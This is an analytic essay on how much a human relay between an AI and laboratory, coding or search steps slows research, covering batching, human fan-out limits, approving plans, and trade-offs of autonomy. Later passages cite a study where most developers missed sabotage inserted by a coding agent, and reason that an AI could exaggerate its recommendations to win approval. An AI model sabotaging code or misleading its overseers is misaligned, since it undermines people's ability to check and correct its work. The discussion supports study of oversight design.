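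A long protocol may also consist of many short steps that an AI could adjust during the experiment. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) presents a specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory instruments so that the agents can reason through each step of an experiment, change its settings in real time and sometimes recover from equipment errors on their own. GPT-5's best joining reaction ran at 50°C, then at 37°C with two added proteins, then at 50°C again. But GPT-5 chose all of these stages before the experiment began, so a person needed to relay the protocol only once.

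Suppose instead that a 24-hour protocol has 48 half-hour stages, and an AI chooses the temperature for each one using a measurement from the previous stage. A ten-minute relay before each stage would add eight hours, or 33%, compared with 0.7% for relaying the whole protocol once. If the person relaying the data went home at 5 p.m., the protocol would stop until morning, and the samples might not survive. Each step here lasts half an hour, although a biologist would probably call the protocol a one-day experiment. It is unclear how often such close control would improve the results, and both GPT-5 projects made progress without it.

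### Clinical trials and field studies

Experiments on people take much longer. Pfizer and BioNTech began the late-stage trial of their COVID-19 vaccine on July 27, 2020, and announced the first evidence that it worked 105 days later, on November 9. This was unusually fast for a trial with about 43,000 participants. Even so, if an AI had recommended the design and a person had taken a full day to pass it on, the delay would have added only about 1% to those 105 days. For a three-year trial, a day adds less than 0.1%.

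Other human work in a trial can take much longer than a relay. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) identifies recruitment as a bottleneck and suggests that AI could help by matching patients to trials, which would reduce manual review of charts and health records. This could shorten the trial without putting the AI in charge of it, because the AI could give its list of suitable patients to the doctors who already run the trial.

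A test of a new wheat variety usually produces one harvest a year, so a one-hour relay delay adds about 0.01% to the test's length. But if a person forwards the AI's planting instructions a week late and misses the sowing season, that can delay the test by a year. A laboratory can largely avoid this by asking the AI for its recommendation well before the deadline, since last year's results will have been available for some time.

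### More ideas than experiments

AI has sped up the work before an experiment much more than the experiment itself. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. They took hours to read, refine hypotheses and interpret data, which would typically take a research team weeks or months, but someone still has to test the hypotheses.

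Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that physical experiments or data collection constrained nearly a quarter of the scientists, and closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering.

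This is reasonable evidence that testing limits the pace of much research, but it relies on scientists' impressions of their own work. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the participants came from online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent AI users. A backlog can also grow because AI makes it easy to produce hypotheses that aren't worth testing. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, but he suspected that many were plausible enough to be worth testing.

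If a laboratory has a backlog, a human relay may slow it even less than the slowdown formula suggests. While the AI waits an hour for a person to pass on its next experiment, the equipment can run someone else's. The AI's project still finishes an hour later, but the laboratory completes as many experiments. Letting the AI submit its experiments directly wouldn't shorten the backlog, and might lengthen it if the AI submitted more than the laboratory could run.

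More robots could save time, but only in some kinds of experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate "mostly some chemistry experiments", that animal work is much harder to automate, and that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. In much of biology, then, the person who would relay the AI's recommendation also has to carry out the experiment. Letting the AI act would save the time before that person starts work, but the experiment would take just as long.

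## Batches, parallel work and the limits of one person's attention

The slowdown formula assumes that an AI has only one step under way at a time and that a person relays every step separately. A laboratory can often do better, because the AI can hand over a list of experiments to run together, and a person can relay for one experiment while another is running. But a list helps only if the AI can choose the experiments before seeing any of their results, and one person can attend to only so many experiments at once.

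### Sending many queries at once

Suppose a bug first appeared in one of 1,048,576 saved versions of a program and has been in every version since. An AI that sees each result before choosing the next test can halve the number of candidate versions each time. It needs 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If a person takes 1.4 minutes to relay each result, the AI waits 28 minutes in total.

The AI could instead choose a group of tests together and have the person relay them all at once, as a batch. Testing 1,023 evenly spaced versions would narrow the search to a stretch of 1,024, and a second batch of 1,023 would find the first faulty version. The AI then waits only 2.8 minutes, but it uses about a hundred times as many tests.

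In general, k equal batches can search n positions with k(n^(1/k) − 1) tests. *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds* (Brânzei, Paparas and Recker, 2020) proves that any method that always finds the answer in k rounds needs on the order of k × n^(1/k) tests, so choosing the tests more cleverly can't reduce their number by more than a constant factor.

| Batches | Tests per batch | Total tests | Time spent waiting for the person |
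|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 28 minutes |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 14 minutes |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 1,023 | 2,046 | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 1.4 minutes |

A little batching halves the wait with ten extra tests, but going from two batches to one takes over a million more tests and saves 1.4 minutes.

The table leaves out the time the tests take. This hardly matters if a computer can run a whole batch at once. If it has to run the tests one after another, at six seconds each, 2,046 tests take nearly three and a half hours. Relaying 20 tests separately would be much faster, at 30 minutes, and five batches would be faster still, at 14.5 minutes.

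Tests can also be expensive. If each one destroyed a $500 sample of an alloy, 20 tests would cost $10,000 and 2,046 would cost over $1 million. Biologists have it easier when they can put hundreds of small reactions on one plate. If the reactions run overnight, three plates with 101 tests each could search a million positions in three nights rather than 20. An AI that controls its own robots would save just as many nights, so batching makes the relay less of a burden but not an advantage.

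### When the AI can't foresee the next question

In the search for the bug, the AI can list every version before it starts. It can't list its lookups in advance when each one depends on the answer to the last, as in the search for the organ builder, where it had to find the name of the church before it could look up the church's history.

Huseynzade (2025), in *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing*, calculated what batching costs for a simple trail of this kind. The trail passes through k tables with m entries each, and the entry at each stage gives the position to read in the next table. Someone who reads one entry at a time needs k reads and k rounds. With only d rounds, the number of reads needed in the worst case is

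(k − d)m + d.

Each round saved therefore requires m − 1 extra reads, because the reader has to read the whole table without knowing where the trail will enter it. The proof rules out any method that needs fewer extra reads, including reading parts of several tables.

With 20 tables of 1,000 entries, for example, 20 rounds need 20 reads, while ten rounds need 10,010. In the search for the bug, going from 20 rounds to ten took only ten extra tests. Canonne and Gur had already shown in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* (2017) that losing one round can be even worse. They constructed problems that a program can solve with roughly k queries in k + 1 rounds, but with one round fewer, it must look at a fixed fraction of all the data.

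These are worst cases, and an AI may be able to guess where a trail leads. If it thinks the composer married in one of three churches, it can request the histories of all three at once. Lin and colleagues' tests of web agents on hard-to-find facts give some idea of how much this helps. When GPT-5 made three searches or page visits per turn instead of one, its average fell from 45.7 turns to 23.8, and its accuracy went from 66% to 68%. With eight per turn, it needed 15.2 turns and answered 63% of the questions correctly. There were only 100 questions, so these differences in accuracy could easily be chance.

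If all the searches had been independent, running them eight at a time would have cut the turns to about seven, including the final answer. Many probably depended on earlier results, although the agent also made some redundant requests to check one source against another.

With a 1.4-minute relay after each turn, making three calls per turn would reduce the time per question from 88 minutes to 47. Batching also reduced the time without a relay, from 25 minutes to 15, so the relayed agent would still take about three times as long.

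Coding agents currently do little batching. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per step, and only about one step in a hundred had more than four. Their agents had no human relay slowing them down, so they could probably batch more if they had to. Batching can make a human relay workable when queries are cheap and either very quick or able to run at the same time. It helps little when each query is expensive, or when the AI needs one answer before it can think of the next question.

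### Running several lines of work

A laboratory with several projects can use the equipment for one while another waits for the person. If model time is negligible, a project with latency ratio r waits r hours for the person for every hour it uses the equipment, so it uses the equipment 1/(1 + r) of the time. About 1 + r independent projects are therefore enough to keep the equipment busy.

Suppose three AIs share one GPU, each run takes five minutes and each relay takes ten. The latency ratio is 2, so three lines of work are enough to keep the GPU busy. The GPU does one run for each AI in turn. When the third run ends, ten minutes have passed since the first ended, and the first AI's next experiment is ready. The GPU completes 12 runs an hour, as many as it would without a relay.

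But each AI gets only four of those runs. A project that needs 100 dependent runs takes 25 hours rather than 8 hours and 20 minutes, no matter how many other projects share the GPU. This may be fine for a laboratory that wants to get the most out of its equipment, but it doesn't help anyone who needs one particular answer soon.

For six-second searches with a ten-minute relay, it would take 101 parallel lines of work to make up for the waiting, and nobody needs to keep a search engine busy. For two-day experiments, one line already uses the equipment 99.7% of the time. Parallel lines are most useful between these extremes, especially when the equipment is expensive. They are also limited at night, because someone using a five-minute training loop like autoresearch would have to queue 192 independent runs to fill the 16 hours when nobody is there.

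For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at a Microsoft research organization who regularly run several coding agents at once. The developers started doing so mainly to fill the time they spent waiting for one agent to finish. Eight usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. Eleven divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One developer found that when agents did overlapping work in the same project, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

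All 14 developers found coordinating and monitoring the agents a burden. They sometimes discovered that an agent had asked a question and had been waiting for an answer ever since, which one developer called "wasting my agent's time." An agent can therefore wait longer because its user is attending to another agent, so the relay latency h in the slowdown formula may rise with each parallel task the person adds.

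Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run together and shows which agents need attention. They gave 16 other developers two sets of six small programming tasks, one with the tool and one without. Developers had 20 minutes for each set. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute.

In each set, two tasks changed the same file and another two had to be done in order, so only about four could sensibly run at once. The developers with the tool were therefore already close to the limit set by the tasks. The experiment also left out reviewing and merging the code, which might have further limited the number of agents.

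### How many experiments can one person serve?

Relay latency is how long the AI waits, and attention per relay is how long the person works. They can be very different. In an earlier example of a ten-minute relay, the person spent seven minutes writing an email and only three on the relay. That person could serve the three AIs that share a GPU, because a result arrives every five minutes and takes three minutes to deal with. If each relay took ten minutes of attention, the person could handle only six an hour, and the GPU would be idle half the time.

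Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for this limit. Olsen and Goodrich call the time a robot can work acceptably without instructions its neglect time (NT), and the work of instructing it the interaction effort (IE). Fan-out is the number of robots one person can effectively operate at once:

fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE.

A robot that needs one minute of instruction and then works for four takes up a fifth of the person's time, so one person can operate five of them.

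For a human relay, the interaction effort is the attention each relay takes, and the neglect time is how long the experiment runs before the AI needs the person again. An experiment is normally idle while the person deals with it, so the average number running is one less than the fan-out. The figures below are based on an assumed five minutes of attention per relay.

| Step duration | Experiments one person can serve | Average number running |
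|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 13 | 12 |
| 48 hours | 577 | 576 |

One person can serve hundreds of two-day experiments but barely one agent that takes six-second steps, and that agent would be working only 2% of the time. Running parallel lines therefore can't make up for the relay delay when steps are fast, because offsetting a ten-minute delay would take 101 lines and about 50 people to serve them.

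The figure of 577 is based on someone relaying results around the clock, which is 2,016 relays a week. A person who works 40 hours a week has time for 480.

It also assumes that results never arrive together. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly five minutes, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the person can start on a result as

5u / (2(1 − u)) minutes,

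where u is the fraction of the time that the person is busy. The wait is 2.5 minutes if they are busy half the time, 10 minutes at 80% and 47.5 minutes at 95%. Even the longest of these, along with the relay itself, adds less than 2% to a two-day experiment. A laboratory with slow experiments can therefore keep its relay staff very busy without losing much time, while one with five-minute experiments can't.

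### Tests of the fan-out formula

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with groups of eight people who raced to find targets in computer-generated mazes using simulated robots. Each person had 18 robots, far more than they were likely to need, and Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number active at once. Fan-out was 1.46 with robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 with robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 with robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. The planning robots reached 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles.

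The controls were the same for all three kinds of robot, so if the formula is right, the interaction effort should have been the same too. Olsen and Wood couldn't see what people were thinking, so they calculated interaction effort by dividing the time robots stayed active after a command by the fan-out. The results were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, and the differences were not statistically significant.

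Slower robots also had a higher fan-out. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out was 2.54 at speed 3, 1.21 at speed 6 and 0.89 at speed 9. Multiplying speed by fan-out gives a rough measure of the total ground covered, which was about the same at all three speeds (7.6, 7.3 and 8.0), even though people could operate nearly three times as many robots at the slowest speed as at the fastest. This fits Olsen and Goodrich's earlier warning that a longer neglect time doesn't by itself make a robot more useful. With the bouncing robots, a fivefold increase in speed reduced fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62 but increased the ground covered by more than 80%.

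Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that slowing a robot can help if it does more along the way, such as examining more rocks. Similarly, a slow experiment might be worthwhile if it produces better data.

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first timed how long a robot could continue by itself from a random position, but this consistently overestimated how long people left a robot alone. People redirected robots that were heading into a dead end, or gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones.

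In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) corrected the model by splitting neglect time into how long a robot can operate by itself and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate gets less accurate. As the researchers had predicted, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out in their study. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed that the new model was more accurate in a different test environment.

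This problem should be less serious for an experiment of fixed length, because the laboratory can set a timer. It is likely to be worse for coding agents, because the time they need varies so much between requests.

*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, however, found that fan-out never overestimated the largest team a person could manage and sometimes underestimated it, depending on how much the times varied and how the person's attention was scheduled. This result comes from mathematical analysis and simulation, which may leave out the misjudgments that Perkins and colleagues studied. *Teams*, a survey of research on people working with robots, treats fan-out as a guideline for designers and defines it only for independent, identical robots.

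Experiments in a laboratory are rarely identical, so 577 is probably unrealistic even with staff around the clock. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction effort into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. There is some evidence for this in Olsen and Wood's work with bouncing robots, where the calculated interaction effort was about 40% higher when people had 4.4 robots active than when they had 1.6.

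When an AI recommends its next experiment, a person who only passes the recommendation on doesn't have to do the planning, may not need to understand the experiment, and could perhaps keep each relay to a minute. But someone who is supposed to notice a dangerous or pointless experiment has to understand it, and five minutes is not much time to recall one project among 577. Long and colleagues cite figures suggesting that coding agents write about six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads, so someone who tried to read everything would fall behind even one agent writing continuously.

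The formula gives a fairly good estimate of what programmers do now. If an average request takes 4.3 minutes and a developer spends 1.4 minutes, the median wait, attending to the result, the fan-out is 4.1, a little above the three sessions that were most common in the interviews. The formula is less accurate for longer tasks. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes a developer who was running changes to four projects, each expected to take one to two hours. At five minutes of attention per task, the formula would allow between 13 and 25 tasks at once. The developer may not have had that many separate tasks to hand out.

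### Approving a plan instead of each step

A person can spend much less time on relays by approving a whole plan or budget and letting the AI run the steps inside it. Each approved unit then counts as one long step in the slowdown formula. If a relay takes ten minutes and each search takes six seconds, the work takes 101 times as long with a relay for every search as it would with none. It takes twice as long if the person approves 100 searches at a time, and 10% longer if they approve 1,000.

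Developers already batch steps when they give a coding agent a request. The average request in the logs from Zhu and colleagues covered 8.8 model calls. Such a request would take less than six minutes with a single 1.4-minute approval, compared with 15 minutes if a person relayed every tool result.

How much freedom this gives the AI depends on what the person approves. A fixed list of queries is a batch, which the AI can't change when the first result comes in. A simple program allows more freedom. In the search for the bug, the AI could write a few lines of code that test the middle version, discard half of the range and repeat. The person would approve the program once, and it would find the bug with 20 tests and a single 1.4-minute wait, which no combination of batches can match. The person could check beforehand that the program only tests saved versions.

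Most research can't be reduced to a program like this, because nobody knows in advance which results will matter or what to do about them. The person has to approve a goal and a limit instead, such as "find the cause of this error, using at most 100 searches." The AI then has autonomy within the unit, because like any agent it runs a search and uses the result to choose the next one.

Someone who proposes this arrangement for web searches or coding has therefore accepted the argument for letting an AI take fast steps by itself. They can still require human approval between units and limit which tools the AI uses within one. Their remaining disagreement with supporters of agents is about what the AI may do and how long it may continue before a person checks.

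The best length for a unit depends on how often the AI goes wrong as well as on the relay. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake about once every M minutes, and the person catches it at the end of the unit, when everything done since the mistake is useless. With units of T minutes and a relay of h minutes, the relays add h/T to the working time and the mistakes waste about T/(2M) of it. The total is smallest when

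T = √(2hM).

If a relay takes ten minutes and a mistake occurs every 500 minutes, the best unit of work is 100 minutes long, and relays and mistakes each add about 10% to the time. Ten-minute units would double the time, and 1,000-minute units would waste most of the work. The best length grows with the square root of the relay time, so a relay that takes four times as long justifies units only twice as long.

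This calculation treats a mistake as lost time, which is reasonable for a bad line of code that someone can delete. It doesn't apply to an email the AI should never have sent or an experiment that uses up the only sample. A person would have to approve those steps individually, however short they are.

Larger units also make it harder for the person to see and correct what is happening. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) describes three experiments in which people could manage much larger teams by commanding robots in groups, but were less able to observe and direct individual robots. The developers in Long and colleagues' experiment completed more tasks with the planning tool, but didn't report significantly more control over their agents or more success in redirecting them.

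Short units are useful only if the person reviewing the work notices mistakes. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

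## Whether lost time measures the value of autonomy

The slowdown formula measures only pace, so it gives the same result for a reviewer who approves bad code as for one who catches it, if both take equally long. Concluding from a slowdown of 2 that a relayed AI is worth half as much as an autonomous one requires four further assumptions: the relay's only drawback is lost time, value is proportional to pace, the person contributes nothing, and experiments in each field will stay the same length. Each assumption can be wrong, so the relayed AI may be worth more or less than half as much.

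### Wages, mistakes and lost detail

A human relay also costs wages. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, values a junior AI researcher's time at $150 an hour. At that rate, 1.4 minutes costs $3.50, and relaying the 45 searches for one hard web question costs about $158. Relaying a two-day experiment would cost $25 even if it took ten minutes of attention, which is little compared with the cost of running most laboratories for two days. Wages are therefore a drawback mainly in fast work, where the delay was already a problem.

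Mistakes matter in slow work too. Suppose a person makes an error in one relay out of 100, such as typing the wrong concentration, and the laboratory has to repeat the experiment. For a 48-hour experiment, this adds an average of 29 minutes per relay, almost three times the ten-minute delay. The total loss is then about 1.4%, compared with 0.3% from delay alone. An error that nobody notices could be worse, because the AI would choose its next experiments based on a false result.

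*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of aviation, where human error now causes most accidents, and says it is unclear whether a pilot overseeing an autopilot makes flying safer. But the share of accidents that pilots cause doesn't show how many they prevent. Similarly, a laboratory would have to compare its total error rate with and without a human relay, because a person also catches some of the AI's errors.

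Results can lose detail when a person relays them to the AI. A person who reports only that three of 200 molecules worked leaves out whatever the AI might have learned from the other 197. *El Agente Fármaco* (Müller, Vakili and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug-discovery agent with a similar problem, because the full results would take up too much of the text the model can read at once. Its software stores the full results in a database and sends the AI a short summary, and the AI looks up any details it needs. On 22 tasks, this system scored higher on average than the same model with ordinary tool calls, although another AI did the scoring and the ordinary tool calls were faster and cheaper.

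These lookups can only read the database, so a laboratory could safely give a tool AI the same access. A person would still start every experiment, but the AI could examine the results as soon as they arrived. This would prevent the loss of detail and remove any delay between the end of the experiment and the person's report.

### Diminishing returns, deadlines and races

With a slowdown of 14.3, an AI completes 70 steps in the time an autonomous AI takes to complete 1,000. If every step is equally valuable, the relayed AI produces 7% of the value. But researchers often find the easiest improvements first, so later steps may be worth much less. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, the relayed AI produces

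ln 70 / ln 1,000 ≈ 62%

of the value. In general, if an autonomous AI would complete n steps and the slowdown is s, the share that remains is 1 − ln s / ln n.

| Slowdown | Steps completed instead of 1,000 | Value kept if all steps are equal | Value kept if value is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.003 times | 997 | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 times | 500 | 50% | 90% |
| 14.3 times | 70 | 7% | 62% |
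| 101 times | 10 | 1% | 33% |

The loss is smaller for longer projects. If the autonomous AI would complete a million steps, a slowdown of 14.3 leaves 81% of the value. (The logarithm gives the first step no value at all, so it is a poor guide to projects with only a few steps.)

METR found some evidence for this pattern in a July 2026 study. Six AI models tried to beat a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The newer models' gains grew roughly with the logarithm of their spending, but even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, improved the training time by only about 1.5%, which is too little to establish the exact shape of the curve. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR retested them, so slowing them down would have lost nothing.

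People's returns seem to have diminished much less. METR estimates that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, and that this hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. The estimate is rough because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI's guesses about how long each change took. If it is right, the agents ran out of the kinds of improvements they could find while others were still possible.

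Even with diminishing returns, a short delay can matter a lot when a project has a deadline. In the earlier example, 100 two-day experiments take 200 days, and ten-minute relays add less than 17 hours. But if the funding ends on day 200 and only the hundredth experiment would have given the answer, the project with relays finishes only 99 experiments and doesn't get the answer.

In a race, finishing second may be worth nothing. If luck played no part, a group that was 0.3% slower than its rival would lose every time. Luck makes such a small difference matter much less. If each group's time varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10%, the slower group still wins about 49% of the time, whereas a group that takes twice as long almost never wins.

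Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects the need for speed to push people out of decisions such as steering vehicles, launching defensive missiles and trading, but not out of long-term planning, where quality matters more. If an AI can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose among. A plan that took people years to make can still include fast responses, as in the United States' nuclear strategy, which has been revised over decades but allows for an immediate counterstrike. Competitive research is somewhere in between, because even if no single experiment is urgent, a ten-minute delay before each of 10,000 experiments that must run in sequence adds up to more than two months.

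### What a person can add

So far the person has only passed on the AI's choices. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes a case where a few minutes of human guidance seem to have achieved more than eight hours of experiments. (Prolific recruits people for online studies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgment is valuable.)

An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 used Karpathy's autoresearch loop to look for better ways of training a small language model. The training data were pairs of answers, labeled to show which one GPT-4 preferred. The agent's score was the share of new pairs on which the trained model agreed with the label, and an untrained model scores 0.500 by definition. The loop allowed 50 experiments of about ten minutes each, and 45 ran. The last version the agent kept scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. The agent had once reached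 0.508 but couldn't repeat the result.

Early in the run, the agent noted that it should try LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged, but it never did. A researcher then showed the same model the results of the whole run and asked it to review them and propose something the loop hadn't explored. It proposed LoRA and also suggested training only on pairs where one answer was clearly better than the other. The resulting model scored 0.628, and a version with a larger set of added weights scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes guiding the AI and did not suggest any particular method.

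Prolific also had 305 people make 1,507 comparisons of the models' answers. The two new models beat the untrained one in 66% and 60% of comparisons. The loop's own final version won 52%, which could easily be chance. The new models' wins make it less likely that the new methods merely raised the score without improving the answers.

The study covers one run, one model and one task, and nobody tested which part of the prompt made the difference. It may not have mattered that the prompt came from a person. The loop prompted the AI for its next experiment, while the researcher asked it to review all the experiments so far. A program could have sent the researcher's request after every ten experiments, and Prolific suggests trying this.

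Other evidence suggests that agents tend to keep making the same kind of change. In the speedrun, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer told METR that the agents' changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs", though the maintainer admired one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way to load the training data. Human contributors more often made changes that would also be useful in other models.

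Software can sometimes break this habit without a person. In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) had a language model run 30 five-minute training experiments in a loop like Karpathy's. In some attempts, the same model periodically read the loop's code and results, then rewrote the code to change how it searched. One rewrite used a method from another field that keeps a search from returning to options it has recently tried. The average improvement in the score was 0.045 with rewriting and 0.009 without, but there were only three attempts of each kind, and one with rewriting gained just 0.011. Simply telling the loop which settings to leave alone and which to explore produced no reliable gain.

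A single prompt doesn't always work either. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a paragraph asking an agent to borrow ideas from other fields was meant to widen its search, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass and its final result didn't improve. An outside program that prevented the agent from stopping did make it search further, although in one run it still found nothing better than its starting point. This makes it hard to tell how much the person, the question and luck each contributed to Prolific's result.

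Comparing an autonomous AI with a person who only passes on messages leaves out closer collaboration between people and AI, which may be the best arrangement. METR warns that its study measures only what agents can do by themselves, and that people assisted by AI might do much better. If people knew when AI would help and used it only then, they should do at least as well as either could alone. In practice they may not know, and METR cites evidence that people sometimes do worse with AI than without it. An experiment that gave some researchers AI assistance and others none would help settle this, but METR says it would be difficult to organize.

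### Direction without delay, and delay for safety

A person can contribute a good deal without handling each step. The five minutes of guidance in Prolific's study were about 1% of the loop's running time. If a person had relayed all 45 experiments at 1.4 minutes each instead of giving that guidance, the relaying would have taken about an hour, and the AI might still never have tried LoRA.

Drexler makes a more general version of this argument. He distinguishes participation, where a person acts within the research process and may delay it, from guidance and monitoring. Guiding research means setting its goals and judging its results, and monitoring it means watching for signs of danger and intervening if necessary. Neither has to delay the next experiment. Drexler concludes that people could direct automated research on basic AI technology, and keep the roles that matter for safety, without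 slowing the research much.

This is a strong reply to the view that the only alternative to a human relay is no human control. But it covers only basic research, such as work on training methods, which Drexler expects to have little direct effect on the outside world. He says developing applications will often require many rounds of work with extensive human involvement. The line between research and work that affects the outside world is also less clear when a research agent has internet access, because a single search can reveal a secret. A human relay could stop that search, but someone who reads about it an hour later can't undo it.

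For some steps, the pause is a benefit. Suppose one query in 10,000 would leak information and cause $100,000 of damage, and a careful reader would catch half of these. Checking a query is then worth $5 on average, while the 1.4 minutes of the reader's time costs $3.50. In the latency ratio, those 1.4 minutes count only as a loss. However, if the reader gets bored and catches only one leak in ten, each check is worth $1, less than it costs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* warns that people will check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and that the AI's summary of a plan may leave out an important drawback.

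An AI might also learn to make its recommendations persuasive rather than accurate. Suppose an experiment is worth 10 points if someone runs it and has a 50% chance of approval if the AI describes it honestly. If training rewards the AI for the value it brings about, an honest description earns 5 points on average, while exaggerating enough to raise the chance of approval to 90% earns 9. Drexler proposes judging advice by the results it would produce if someone accepted it. The recommendation would then earn 10 points however the AI described it, so the AI would gain nothing by exaggerating. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers competing for users may still prefer an AI whose advice is appealing.

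### When two-day calculations take seconds

The length of a step can change too. Chemists looking for a drug want to know how tightly each candidate molecule binds to a particular protein. They can measure this in a laboratory or estimate it with a detailed simulation of how the atoms move. *Boltz-2* (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) introduced an AI model that learned from millions of earlier measurements to predict how tightly a molecule binds. On a standard set of four proteins, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the measured values. This was close to the accuracy of the best simulations, and the model was more than 1,000 times as fast as they were.

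In *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that Boltz-2 took about 77 seconds per molecule on one GPU for a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. Their detailed simulation of the same protein needed 25 separate runs per molecule, each lasting up to 112 minutes, so one GPU of the kind they used for it would need up to 47 hours. For the same chemist's question, a ten-minute relay would add about 0.4% to the 47-hour simulation but make the 77-second prediction take nearly nine times as long.

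Agents already use this shortcut. In *ToolMol* (2026), a language model proposes molecules and uses scores from Boltz-2 to improve its proposals. Passaro and colleagues paired Boltz-2 with a different program for generating molecules, and one search used 117,000 predictions. If a person had relayed each prediction, at 1.4 minutes per relay, the relays alone would have taken 114 days without a break.

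Nobody would relay the predictions one at a time. Müller and colleagues designed their agent so that one request can start calculations for a collection of molecules. Wan and colleagues used Boltz-2 on 16,780 molecules with 32 GPUs, which by their figures should have taken about 11 hours, so a single ten-minute relay would have added about 1.5% to the run time. A faster method makes the relay a problem only if the AI uses some of the predictions to choose the next molecules. If it uses the extra speed to test a larger collection at once, the step may take as long as before.

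### When the slow experiment is still necessary

A fast prediction can replace a slow experiment only if it is accurate enough for the decision at hand. Passaro and colleagues tested Boltz-2 on eight sets of unpublished measurements from the drug company Recursion. The correlation between predictions and measurements was above 0.55 on three sets, but performance on the other five was limited.

Wan and colleagues found no correlation between Boltz-2's predictions and their detailed simulations among the 100 molecules that Boltz-2 ranked highest for each protein. They conclude that Boltz-2 can't replace detailed simulation for choosing among the best candidates. This conclusion calls for some caution because they developed the simulation method themselves, and it did worse than Boltz-2 when they compared both with laboratory measurements. For a protein involved in cancer, the correlation with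 over 1,000 measurements was 0.77 for Boltz-2 and 0.23 for the simulation. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to inconsistent measurements and partly to similar molecules in Boltz-2's training data.

Another result doesn't depend on the simulation. When they ran Boltz-2 twice on the same molecules, some predictions differed by as much as 1.5 kilocalories per mole, while the predictions for the top 100 molecules were all within 1.0 of each other. The order of the top 100 may therefore be largely due to chance. A chemist could reasonably use Boltz-2 to reject thousands of poor candidates, but would need a laboratory test to choose the best of those left.

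Slow tests are also necessary for anything very different from the training data. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) concludes that Boltz-2 generalizes poorly to new kinds of protein. It cites tests in which researchers altered the part of the protein where the molecule binds. This should have changed the predictions a lot, but they hardly changed.

The more candidates an AI tests, the more false successes it finds. If ten molecules out of 10,000 are good, and a predictor approves all ten and 1% of the bad ones, about 110 molecules pass and 100 of them are bad. An AI that keeps adjusting its molecules to raise their predicted scores could do even worse, because it may find flaws in the predictor rather than better drugs. Similarly, in robotics, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator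 adjusted to familiar robot controllers may misjudge a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits an error in the simulation.

How much slow testing remains depends a good deal on the question. *RoboWorld* (2026) repeated a real-world comparison of eight robot controllers in a simulator that generates video of what the robot would see. The simulation took only 100 GPU hours, and its ranking of the controllers closely matched the real one. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) addressed the harder question of how often a controller would succeed in the real world. Their method repeats some of the simulated trials with a real robot and uses the difference in results to correct the estimate from simulation. For example, if a robot succeeds in 70% of all simulated trials, but its success rate on the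 repeated trials is 10 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the corrected estimate is 60%.

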